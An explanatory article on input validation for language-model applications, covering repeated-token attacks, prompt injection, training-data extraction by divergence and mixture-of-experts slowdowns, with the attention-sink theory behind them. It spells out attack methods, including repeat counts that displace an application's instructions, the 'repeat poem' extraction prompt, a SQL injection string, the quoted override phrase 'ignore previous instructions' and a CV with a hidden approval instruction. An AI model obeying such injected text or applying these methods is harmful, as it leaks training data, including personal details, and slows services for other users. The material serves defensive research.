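# Input validation for language model systems: detecting repetitive and anomalous prompts

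## What input validation does, and why free text defeats most of it

Input validation means checking data against stated rules before a program acts on it. Programmers have long applied it to web forms and database queries, and they now also apply it to prompts, the text that users give to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some prompts cause trouble simply because they are repetitive. Suppose a customer types "ticket" three thousand times into an airline's chatbot and then asks how many bags she may bring. Some models respond to this kind of prompt with text unrelated to the question, as engineers at Dropbox reported in 2023. Most web form checks would let the prompt pass because it contains only ordinary letters, spaces and a question mark.

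### How text reaches a model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "ticket" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Each model family has its own tokenizer, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute how likely every token in the vocabulary is to come next, then adds one of the likely ones to the sequence. It repeats this until the reply is complete.

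The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. In most systems, it has to hold both the prompt and the reply. Windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens are now common, so three thousand copies of "ticket" fit easily.

The customer's words seldom reach the model alone. The airline's developers write a fixed text, perhaps "You answer questions about our flights. Use only the policy below", and leave a slot for the policy and another for the question. This fixed text with its slots is the prompt template. For each request the application fills the slots, joins everything into one string and sends that to the tokenizer. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* traces a whole class of attacks to this design, in which the model processes instructions and data together. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation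 whose lists of software risks many security teams use as a checklist.)

### A date field and a database query

The airline's booking form is an example of validation that works. The server receives whatever the customer enters in the departure date field as a string of characters. A date written as year, month and day has ten characters, so the server rejects anything longer before doing any further work. It then checks the type by parsing the string as a date, which fails for "2026-11-31" because November has thirty days. Finally, it checks the range. The airline sells seats up to eleven months ahead, so the server rejects valid dates outside that period. MDN's *Input validation*, a reference page for web developers, calls checks on format syntactic and checks on content semantic.

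The format check relies on a grammar, a complete description of a well-formed entry: four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits. Because the description is complete, a short program can decide whether any string conforms. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests building whole systems on this principle. Designers would describe all acceptable input in a formal language and place a recogniser for that language between the raw input and the rest of the program.

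The server can check the departure airport against an allow-list, which names the acceptable values (say, the forty airports that the airline serves) and rejects everything else. A deny-list names the unacceptable values and accepts everything else. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* and MDN both recommend the allow-list because it rejects values its author didn't anticipate. MDN illustrates the difference with JavaScript that checks whether a number is between zero and ten. The allow-list version accepts the input if it is at least zero and at most ten, while the deny-list version rejects it if it is below zero or above ten. The two versions agree on numbers, but JavaScript evaluates all four comparisons as false for the word "abc", so the allow-list version rejects it and the deny-list version accepts it.

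Deny-lists do even worse against someone trying to get past them. To keep attackers' code out of its pages, a site might block the HTML tag that introduces a script. NCC Group's *The disadvantages of a blacklist-based approach to input validation* (2018) shows that an attacker can get around this block by using an image tag with a broken address, which can carry code that runs when the image fails to load.

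The database query brings in a different kind of protection. To find a booking, the application might paste the customer's surname into a command in SQL, the language of most databases:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

An attacker who enters `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a surname changes the command itself:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The second condition holds for every row, so the database returns every booking. This attack is called SQL injection. A deny-list that blocks apostrophes would stop this attempt, but it would also reject every passenger named O'Brien. A better remedy is a parameterised query, in which the application first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. After the database has worked out the command's structure, the application supplies the surname as a value to compare with a column. The database therefore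 treats the attacker's string as a surname, and it matches no passenger. This works without anyone recognising the string as an attack, which is why MDN describes general input validation as a first line of defence against such attacks and not the primary one.

### The same rules applied to a prompt

Free text was hard to validate well before language models. OWASP's older advice on validation, quoted in ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python*, calls free-text fields the most difficult to validate. CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail*, which reproduces MITRE's catalogue entry on improper input validation, likewise warns that validation may not be enough where a program must accept free-form text. Web developers could work around the problem because they knew where the text would end up. A comment on a web page can contain anything, provided that the application converts its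 angle brackets into harmless equivalents before display. OWASP's *C5*, an entry in its 2018 list of protective controls, describes a harder case, in which users must be free to submit HTML and neither validation nor escaping helps. Even that case has a workable answer, because HTML has a grammar and a library can parse the markup and remove the dangerous parts. No such conversion exists for a prompt, because escaping characters in an English sentence does not make it inert for a model.

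The airline's rules catch little when applied to the prompt that repeats "ticket" three thousand times. The prompt passes the type check because it is a string. A length check could catch its roughly 21,000 characters, but an application that summarises contracts has to accept a ten-page contract of about 30,000. A range check needs a number, so somebody must first decide what to measure, such as the share of repeated phrases. An allow-list of characters admits every letter in "ticket". An allow-list of words would have to include names, misspellings, product codes and other languages, and it would also admit "ticket".

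A deny-list can block prompts that repeat "ticket", but an attacker can then repeat "luggage", any of the tens of thousands of other entries in a typical tokenizer's vocabulary, or a phrase made of several. Filters for hostile instructions have the same problem. Blocking "ignore previous instructions" accomplishes little because an attacker can word the request in countless other ways. A check that measures repetition itself partly avoids this problem, because swapping one word for another leaves the amount of repetition unchanged. Such a check has other weaknesses.

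No grammar defines a valid prompt. People send chatbots half-sentences, tables, error logs, song lyrics and code, and a recogniser that accepted all of these would accept nearly anything. RAND, the American research institute, still includes strict validation that filters "harmful or sensitive data inputs" among its controls against prompt injection. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves open how a program can identify harmful inputs, which is most of the difficulty with free text.

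The remaining protection in the booking system, and the strongest, is the separation of code from data. Prompt injection is an attack in which text intended as data acts on the model as an instruction. The name resembles SQL injection, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the centre's website, that the comparison is dangerous. He worries that security engineers will expect a fix of the same kind.

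David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. A SQL database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data, so a parameterised query can enforce a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark the passages that are data. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy because the underlying technology lacks that distinction.

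Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would probably not solve the problem of repetitive prompts. Three thousand copies of "ticket" contain no instruction, so an application could correctly label them as data, but the model would still have to process them. A parameterised query makes a strange surname harmless partly because the database's designers have specified that the engine compares the characters of any surname and reports whether they match. Nobody has written such a specification for a language model. Its behaviour comes from training on a large amount of text, and its developers learn how it responds to an unusual prompt by trying the prompt. Someone writing a date check can look up which dates the booking system handles, but someone writing a prompt check has to find the troublesome inputs by experiment, and may have to do so again when the model changes.

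### What carries over

Some conventional checks survive the move, mostly those that never depended on what the text means.

Length caps are the most useful of these checks. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers attacks that exhaust a service's computing capacity or its owner's budget, including oversized inputs and streams of requests that overflow the context window. For input validation, it recommends only a reasonable size limit. A developer can calculate that limit from the context window. If the window holds 8,000 tokens, the template takes 600, the policy document takes 4,000 and the reply needs 1,000, then 2,400 remain for the customer. The count should come from the tokenizer of the model that will receive the prompt, because the number of tokens per character varies a good deal. A long run of spaces may become a handful of tokens, while a single emoji can take several.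 Tokenizing a huge string also takes time, so a rough cap on characters should come first. Without a cap, an application that discards the oldest tokens to make room may discard its own instructions.

How much a length cap achieves depends on the application. An airline's chatbot can refuse questions longer than a thousand characters without losing many customers. That limit alone would stop the prompt with three thousand tickets, but a prompt with a hundred and forty would still get through.

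Encoding checks also apply to free text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often provides several ways to write text that looks the same. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore advises programmers to convert untrusted input to a standard form before validating it. OpenSSF's *Normalize/canonicalize strings before validating them to prevent risky strings such as ../../../../passwd* gives the example of a character named "one dot leader", which looks like a full stop and becomes one under the conversion known as NFKC. A repetition check that skips this step may count two visually identical words as different. However, NFKC also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, which spoils a formula, and it leaves some invisible characters in place, which need a separate rule. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains why invisible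 text matters: content can affect a model without being visible to a person.

Ordinary validation works fully on any part of the input that has a structure. The airline can take the date, route and booking number through form fields, check each against a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values), and use free text only for the question. If a request names an airport that the drop-down menu didn't offer, somebody has probably bypassed the form, which MDN treats as a strong sign of a deliberate attack.

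Request limits apply regardless of a prompt's content. OWASP recommends per-user quotas, timeouts on expensive operations, and monitoring for unusual patterns of consumption. These measures cap the total damage from prompts that all other checks miss, but a single bad prompt from a new user falls well within any quota.

OWASP replaced its 2025 list in August 2026. Prompt injection remains first in the new list, and unbounded consumption has risen from tenth to sixth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents remain relatively few, so the top ranking depends heavily on expert judgement.

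### The case for structure around the model

Many security engineers would put more emphasis on controlling what the model can do than on checking prompts. A program that cannot tell good prompts from bad ones can still limit the model's actions. Traditional input validation still fully applies there, because the rest of the system does not have to accept free text from the model.

David C takes this position, and wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with fixed rules, that constrain the system's actions, and less on keeping malicious content away from the model. He cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A model that reads e-mail from strangers would then have no access to any tool that a stranger could not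 use. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* similarly suggests that developers who cannot parameterise a model's input can parameterise what the model sends to other systems. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends checking that a model's output has the expected format before an app displays it or acts on it. If the airline's model can only propose a booking change by filling in a date, a route and a booking number, the server can validate those three values exactly as it validates the form.

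Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, drew the same lesson when OWASP (2026) announced the new edition. He called for designs that assume a model will sometimes fail or be fooled, and that place enforceable controls on what it can access and do. Research has so far focused more on inputs. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of models that use tools. About two thirds dealt with attacks through the input, and fewer than one in twenty with weaknesses in the actions a system can take. These proportions reflect how much each problem has been studied, not how dangerous it is, but designers who follow Wilson's advice have less published testing to draw on.

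Structuring the input has a more mixed record. Structured queries put instructions and data into separate fields and train the model to obey only the instructions. According to IBM, early tests found that this method considerably reduces the success of some injections, but it requires retraining, suits open-ended chatbots poorly, and fails against some automated attacks. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (Fasha, Sowan and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as an initial blueprint, a second language model that compares each input with the organisation's written policies. The second model has to read the same untrusted text as the first, so it also lacks a boundary between instructions and data.

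The argument for outer structure seems right for systems that act on the world, and a team with time for only one measure should probably restrict the model's privileges rather than build a filter. The argument applies less well to repetitive prompts. An output schema helps where the application expects a date and a route, because a page of unrelated text will fail to parse. But a chatbot's replies are free text, which no schema describes, so if the model starts to emit passages from its training data, they reach the user in the replies that the airline has to allow. Output checks are even less able to protect computing time, because the service has already used it by the time there is output to check.

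## What repetitive inputs make language models do

Researchers have linked repetitive inputs to three failures. A model may stop following its instructions, reproduce passages from its training data, or take so long to start replying that it delays other users of the same service. The evidence on lost instructions and leaked text comes mostly from models that OpenAI offered in 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has since blocked the prompts involved. The evidence on delays is from 2026 and concerns a design that many current models share.

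### Lost instructions

Engineers at Dropbox came across the problem in April 2023 during a security review of the company's AI products. That July, *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) described a test in which they sent two questions in one prompt to GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. One question asked for the name of the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the other for the meaning of life. The engineers separated the questions with carriage returns, invisible characters that move a cursor back to the start of its line. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when there was one carriage return between them, but only the question about life when there were 350.

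The result depended on what the engineers repeated as well as how often. They tried 4,000 backspace characters, about as many as the model's context window could hold, and GPT-3.5 still answered both questions. When they wrote each backspace as a backslash and the letter b, 450 were enough to make it skip the film question.

Another of their experiments came closer to a real product. The engineers wrote a template that told the model to answer only from a supplied text and to reply "I'm afraid I don't know that, Dave" to anything else. The supplied text was "Hello, this is a test." They asked for the title of a 1982 science fiction film about a computer program, which the text doesn't contain. GPT-3.5 gave the fixed reply when about 330 spelled-out backspaces preceded the question, but named the film when there were about 590. With about 3,800, it responded to a request for the first hundred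 words of the prompt with the first hundred digits of pi. Rewording the template made no difference.

The airline's template has the same layout, so a long run of "ticket" at the start of the customer's text falls between the rules and the question.

In October 2023 the Dropbox engineers found that repeating ordinary words has this effect too. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) repeated the word "dog" 16,000 times between the same two questions and sent the prompt to a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window. The model again did not answer the film question. It answered the other with "It is to be a good person" and repeated that sentence until the window was full. In another test, they put 3,500 copies of "accomplishment" before a question about the supplied text, and the answer was about the health of dogs.

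These tests led the engineers to blame repeated tokens instead of repeated characters. The distinction matters when counting repeats because two prompts that look almost the same can contain quite different token sequences. In these models' tokenizer, for example, "accomplishment" is one token with a space before it and three tokens without one.

Both Dropbox reports show individual replies, but not how often the effect occurred over many attempts. Apart from the backspace test, they also don't compare a repetitive filler with a varied one of equal length. They establish that a run of one token can displace an application's instructions, but they are a poor guide to how likely this is. GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window withstood the backspaces, but GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window failed in similar ways once the engineers added 10,000 or more. A normal response to a few hundred copies is therefore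 weak evidence that a new model will handle ten thousand.

### Leaked training text

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Before offering a model as a chatbot, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, a step known as alignment. Alignment appeared to stop ChatGPT from reproducing its training text, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) showed that a repeated word could make it do so again.

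Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with an attack that worked on models without alignment. They sent GPT-3.5 short random snippets of Wikipedia and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to passages copied from known web text, according to the study's peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. A related OpenAI model without the chatbot training produced about forty times as much copied text.

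When asked to repeat the word "poem" forever, GPT-3.5 did so several hundred times before it drifted into unrelated text, a shift that researchers call divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small part consisted of real passages from the web. The model also diverged when the prompt contained only the repeated word, without a request to repeat it, often after fewer than 200 repeats.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues checked whether such passages came from it by comparing them with a nine-terabyte corpus, merged from four large public collections of training text. They indexed the corpus with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text that lets a program find a passage without reading the whole corpus. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared in the corpus exactly. To account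 for coincidental matches when setting this threshold, they compared the corpus with news articles written after it. They found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that number to be safe.

Researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different memorised examples. The 2025 version of the paper gives the count as 27,171. The share of output copied from training data was 150 times as high with the repeated word as with the Wikipedia snippets. The examples included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, snippets of code and a Bitcoin address. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

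The researchers searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and looked up each candidate in the corpus to make sure that the model had not invented it. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs they tested. All of these outputs came from the attack, so the figure does not measure how often personal information appears in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The 2025 version reports a lower figure, 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, but it counts only phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

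These numbers probably understate how much the model copied, because the corpus contains only part of the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found 150 of the outputs online, while the corpus had contained only 70. However, the attacker could not control which passages came out. A customer of the airline who repeats "ticket" will therefore not obtain other customers' bookings unless the model was trained on them. The people most exposed are those whose details are in the developer's training data.

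In the 2023 tests, only words that form a single token caused GPT-3.5 to diverge. Given a word of several tokens, the model either kept repeating it or replied that the task would not be productive. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors, describes sequences of two or three tokens as more variable in their effect, which fits later results better. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood used repeated two-token phrases to obtain memorised text from GPT-3.5 and also from GPT-4, on which Nasr and colleagues' attack had not worked. They had to repeat one phrase 12,000 times before GPT-4 responded with verses from the Book of Genesis. OpenAI was by then filtering prompts that repeated a single token, and it extended the filter to phrases later that month.

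The "poem" prompt from the extraction experiment probably no longer works on ChatGPT, since Nasr and colleagues describe that attack as patched. They add that the general problem, in which a model's output loses its connection with the prompt, remains.

### Divergence in later models

The same researchers looked for divergence in twelve models whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. All twelve diverged, at very different rates, but they seldom produced memorised text. LLaMA 65B, the largest model for which the paper gives a figure, produced it in fewer than 0.14% of cases.

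Google has repeated the test on its own models, and its results are the most useful public figures for models newer than GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, according to Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the next generations, describes another 3,750 attempts, split evenly among 125 single-token characters. The two smaller Gemini 2.0 models, Flash and Flash-Lite, diverged about 69% of the time, and the Gemini 2.5 family about 59%. In many of the other attempts, the model refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request.

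Divergence thus became no rarer between 2024 and 2025, at least in this family of models, but leaks seem to have become less serious. About 0.35% of the text that Gemini 1.5 Pro produced after diverging matched training data, and it came from 23 documents. For the later models the share was roughly 0.2%, and Google found that the matching text was often boilerplate code or standard web content.

These percentages measure how often a model fails to keep repeating the same character, a task that hardly any customer would set. A model that fails at this would not necessarily also overlook a real question after a long run of "ticket", which is what the Dropbox engineers tested. Overlooking a question matters more for most applications, but no comparable figures for recent models seem to be public.

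*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that asking a model to repeat a token is an unreliable way to make it diverge, and that much of the text after a divergence is meaningless and shows no sign of memorisation. These results may differ from Google's simply because the models and prompts were different. Both findings suggest that developers building a check need to test the model their application uses.

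Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a milder test, in which users send nothing but "hi", message after message. *Section 7*, an online summary of that part of the report, lists the responses of several models. Claude Opus 4 offered a fact about each successive number, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. These responses don't resemble the failures of 2023, but the test was also much easier, because the model's own replies separate the greetings and the repeated tokens never form the long unbroken run that the Dropbox engineers used.

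Repetition can cause errors even when it is a legitimate part of the task. In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) asked models to copy a series of repeated words and found that the models did worse as the series grew. According to a summary by the software company ZenML (ZenML's *Context Rot*), some models produced random words that were not in the input, and others reached their output limit too early. Repetition may not be the main cause, because a longer series also requires a longer copy, and each mistake in the copy becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word. Chroma sells a product for choosing what to put into a prompt, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly. However, its other tests, which used varied text, found a similar decline.

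### Slower service

A repetitive prompt can also delay a service, whatever the model writes in reply. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such delays to mixture of experts, now a standard design for large models.

In a conventional model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. This design allows a model to have a very large number of weights while using only a fraction of them for each token.

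Operators of large models often put different experts on different GPUs. With ordinary text, each GPU gets a similar amount of work because varied tokens go to different experts. The router chooses experts using the numbers that represent a token at that layer, and these are nearly identical for thousands of copies of the same word, so the copies all go to the same few experts. The GPUs that hold those experts take longer to finish, and the others have to wait for them before the next step can begin.

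A short formula gives the worst case. Suppose the router picks *k* experts for each token, and the operator has spread the experts over *D* GPUs with *m* on each. If the work were even, each GPU would do *k*/*D* of it per token. The most that a single GPU can be asked to do is the smaller of *k* and *m*, so its load can reach

min(*k*, *m*) ÷ (*k*/*D*)

times its fair share. Mixtral on eight GPUs has *k* = 2 and *m* = 1, which gives 1 ÷ 0.25, or four times. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts and uses eight per token. On eight GPUs, *m* is 16 and the result is eight times.

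Actual delays were well below these limits. The researchers took 2,048 prompts from real chats, each between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and replaced none, half or all of them with repetitive prompts. They ran 13 models and measured the time to first token, the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the answer. On eight GPUs, this delay rose by 20% to 148% when all the prompts were repetitive, and by 7% to 65% when half of them were. The table shows the increases for five of the models.

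| Model | Half repetitive, 8 GPUs | All repetitive, 8 GPUs | All repetitive, 2 GPUs | All repetitive, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 148% | 23% | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 91% | 8% | – |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 10% | 28% | 8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 22% | 14% | 115% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | 22% | 4% | – |

(A dash means that the model or the serving software did not allow that number of GPUs.)

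The measured slowdown is smaller than the theoretical one partly because an attacker cannot choose which experts the router picks. Those experts may sit on different GPUs, which keeps the work fairly even. The experts also account for only part of the computing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, the experts' share of the work took 89% longer, but the first token arrived only 22% later. As the table shows, the problem grows with the number of GPUs, so large services are more vulnerable than small ones.

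The delay also affects people who sent normal prompts. A serving system processes prompts from several users together in a batch, and nobody in the batch gets a first token until the slowest GPU has finished. Later requests have to wait behind that batch. For an operator that has promised 99% of its users a first token within a certain time, Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would raise the share of requests missing that target from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%. An attacker might not need many prompts, because the batches in these tests held 16,384 tokens and a single prompt of 8,000 tokens could fill nearly half of one.

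The team also tested eight commercial interfaces to models of this kind. They sent each one 100 repetitive and 100 normal prompts, all with a length of 20,000, and asked for a single token in reply. The repetitive prompts took on average about 1.9 to 7.1 times as long, depending on the interface, and the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 1.5 to 4.7 times. The experiment is convincing evidence of the delay but weaker evidence of its cause, because the team could not see how the providers had arranged their GPUs or what else was in each batch. Some of the ratios are much larger than those from the team's own machines, so something besides routing may have contributed.

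Short repetitive prompts disturb the router as much as long ones do. The researchers varied the prompt length from 100 to 16,384 tokens on two models, with five different sets of instructions in front, and the repeated tokens went to the same narrow group of experts each time. The test did not measure response times, but a 100-token prompt adds very little work to the busy GPU, so on its own it should hardly delay anyone. A length cap therefore still helps, unless an attacker can get around it by sending many short prompts.

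Blocking particular words helps much less, because nearly any token in the vocabulary could produce the bottleneck when each GPU held a single expert. Operators can instead spread the experts that receive the most repeated tokens over different GPUs. In a simulation, this reduced the imbalance considerably for some models but did nothing for Llama-4-Scout, which uses only one expert per token. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of GPUs until serving software balances the load better, but that gives up part of the design's efficiency. A company that rents its model through an interface can make neither change, because it controls only the prompt.

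### Repetition by accident

The repetition in these experiments was deliberate, but in practice a person may well send a repetitive prompt without knowing it. Software that extracts text from a damaged PDF can output the same line hundreds of times. A program that collects web pages may include the same menu and cookie notice with each page. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, may retry a failing command repeatedly and add the same error message to its prompt each time.

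Very little is public about how often such inputs cause problems. Breitenbach and Wood warn of prompts that "inadvertently incur expensive computational workloads", but their examples are all deliberate, including short requests that lead to very long outputs. The earlier Dropbox report notes that source code and binary files can legitimately contain control characters, but doesn't say whether such files ever confused a model. A project note by one of the people behind Chroma's report, also titled *Context Rot*, mentions agents that made the same mistake several times late in a long task. The remark is informal and doesn't establish whether the repetition in the agents' records caused the mistakes or was only a record of them.

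Results from deliberate tests apply only partly to accidental repetition. An attacker can choose an effective token, copy it exactly and place it just before the question, while accidental copies are often longer, slightly different from each other and separated by other text. Copies that differ slightly may still be harmful. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), which links divergence to attention sinks (tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention), found that runs of similar tokens can have the same effect as runs of identical ones. None of these studies tested copies spread over a long document.

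The router assigns tokens to experts regardless of why they were sent, so a page of dots from a badly converted table of contents should crowd the same experts, and cause the same delays, as an attack that repeats the same token. One such page would probably go unnoticed in a busy service, but a nightly job that sends ten thousand files from the same faulty scanner could fill whole batches with such pages every night.

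## Why repetition disturbs the model

The best explanation of divergence so far starts with the similarity between copies of a repeated token, which also overloads experts in mixture-of-experts models. In several open models, the internal representations of a long run of one token come to resemble that of a token at the very start of a text. The model may then continue as if nothing had come before the run. Researchers have good evidence for this change in the representations, less for its role in lost instructions, and very little for its role in leaking training text.

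### Attention and the first token

A model holds a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which brings in information from other tokens. When the airline's model processes "bags" in a customer's question, for instance, attention can bring in information from the policy's sentence about bags. The layer computes three more lists from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To revise token i, it compares the query of i with the key of each token up to and including i, and a function called softmax converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

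yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight it receives. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The second half of the layer processes each token separately, through thousands of small units called neurons, and adds the result to the hidden state.

Causal masking limits each token's attention weights to that token and earlier ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore adds nothing from other tokens to the first token, while every later token can draw on that token.

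The attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. A common explanation, described by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, is that the spare weight collects on tokens that carry little information. A token that draws a large share of the attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. In LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, and in other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Sinks appear to be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks stop information from different tokens from blending too much as it passes through the layers.

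### A run of tokens as a new document

Nasr and colleagues, whose "poem" experiment produced the leaked text, proposed an explanation for divergence that they labelled speculation. During training, developers often join several documents into one long example, with a special marker between them. The text before a marker is usually unrelated to the text after it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text when predicting what follows. OpenAI prevents users from inserting this marker into a prompt, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect, and that the model then in effect starts a new document in the style of its training text.

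They tested the idea on LLaMA 7B by comparing the last-layer queries of repeated tokens with the query of the model's start marker. As the number of repetitions grew, the queries quickly became very similar to the marker's, which did not happen with random prompts. However, LLaMA 7B produced no training text when it diverged, so this test cannot show that the resemblance leads to leaks.

They also measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was to keep repeating a word. They used this model because OpenAI published token probabilities for it but not for the chat model they had attacked. For words of one token, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats, but for words of two or three tokens it was still above 99% after several thousand. Length and repetition alone did not produce divergence, so an explanation has to account for something peculiar to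 unbroken runs of a single token.

### How a repeated token becomes a sink

Itay Yona and four colleagues offered such an explanation in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They noticed that in LLaMA-2's middle layers, the copies in a long run of "the" receive about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence does. They then traced how the first token comes to receive so much attention.

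The process begins in the first attention layer. In LLaMA-2, this layer's queries and keys make a token give little weight to itself and more to other tokens. The first token has no others to draw on, so it gives all its weight to itself, and its hidden state ends up so clearly separated from those of later tokens that a single neuron can distinguish them. The layer thus marks the first token without direct information about position. It responds to a token that has only itself to draw on, which in ordinary text happens only at the start.

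Soon afterwards, one or two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's hidden state. Yona and colleagues call these sink neurons. The enlarged hidden state attracts attention in later layers, and the token becomes a sink.

In the prompt with three thousand copies of "ticket", a copy near the end of the run can draw on thousands of earlier tokens, but most of them are also "ticket" and have the same value in the first layer. Averaging identical values gives that same value, so the result is close to what a lone "ticket" would produce. The first layer therefore marks the copy as it would mark a first token, and the sink neurons enlarge that mark. As a result, the prompt can have a great many sinks in the middle, rather than just the one that an ordinary prompt has at the start.

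### The convergence result

Yona and colleagues also proved that the resemblance becomes complete as the run grows. Let Sₙ be a text of k fixed tokens followed by n copies of a token x, and let S\* be a text that contains only x. Write T(Sₙ) for the model's output at the last copy and T(S\*) for its output at the lone token. Then

‖T(Sₙ) − T(S\*)‖ → 0 as n → ∞

The difference between the two outputs shrinks towards zero, whatever the k tokens are. After enough copies of "ticket", the model's state is the same as if the airline had written no instructions.

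The proof for a single layer is short. Softmax can give no token more than e^δ ÷ n of the weight, where δ is a constant that depends on how far apart the scores can be. The k tokens before the run can therefore receive at most k·e^δ ÷ n in total, and the rest goes to copies of x. If r is the size of the largest value, the output of attention differs from that of the lone token by at most

2·r·k·e^δ ÷ n

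Doubling the length of the run halves this limit, and doubling the length of the instructions doubles it. The proof extends to many layers, assuming a small change in a layer's input causes a proportionately small change in its output.

If every token received equal weight, 600 tokens of instructions would have 17% of the weight at the end of a run of 3,000 copies, and 2% after 30,000. Real models distribute weight very unevenly, which is why the bound includes δ. Since δ can be large, the theorem can't be used to calculate how many copies are enough in practice. Yona and colleagues tested for convergence in LLaMA-2 by comparing the first attention layer's output for a lone word with its output for the same word repeated up to 500 times after a short prefix. For the four words they show, the outputs clearly converged within that range.

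The theorem explains the Dropbox results only in part. It describes the last token of the run, whereas the Dropbox engineers put a question after the run. The question's tokens also have less weight available for the instructions, but by the same argument this would be true if the filler were long and varied. If repetition does more harm than length alone, the extra harm must come from something like the false sinks. Yona and colleagues did not measure how those sinks affect how well a model follows an application's instructions.

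### Repeat counts, ablation and a patch

Creating a sink took 450 copies in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Three thousand copies of "ticket" would exceed the number needed in the first three models but not in Llama 3 8B.

These counts are a poor basis for safe limits because they describe the model's internal state rather than its replies. Pythia-12B, an open research model, responded to just 50 copies of "as" with a paragraph about 3D printing. Yona and colleagues present this as leaked training data because a web page in the training set makes the same points. But the paragraph paraphrases the page, so it would not count as memorised under Nasr and colleagues' definition, which requires 50 identical tokens in a row.

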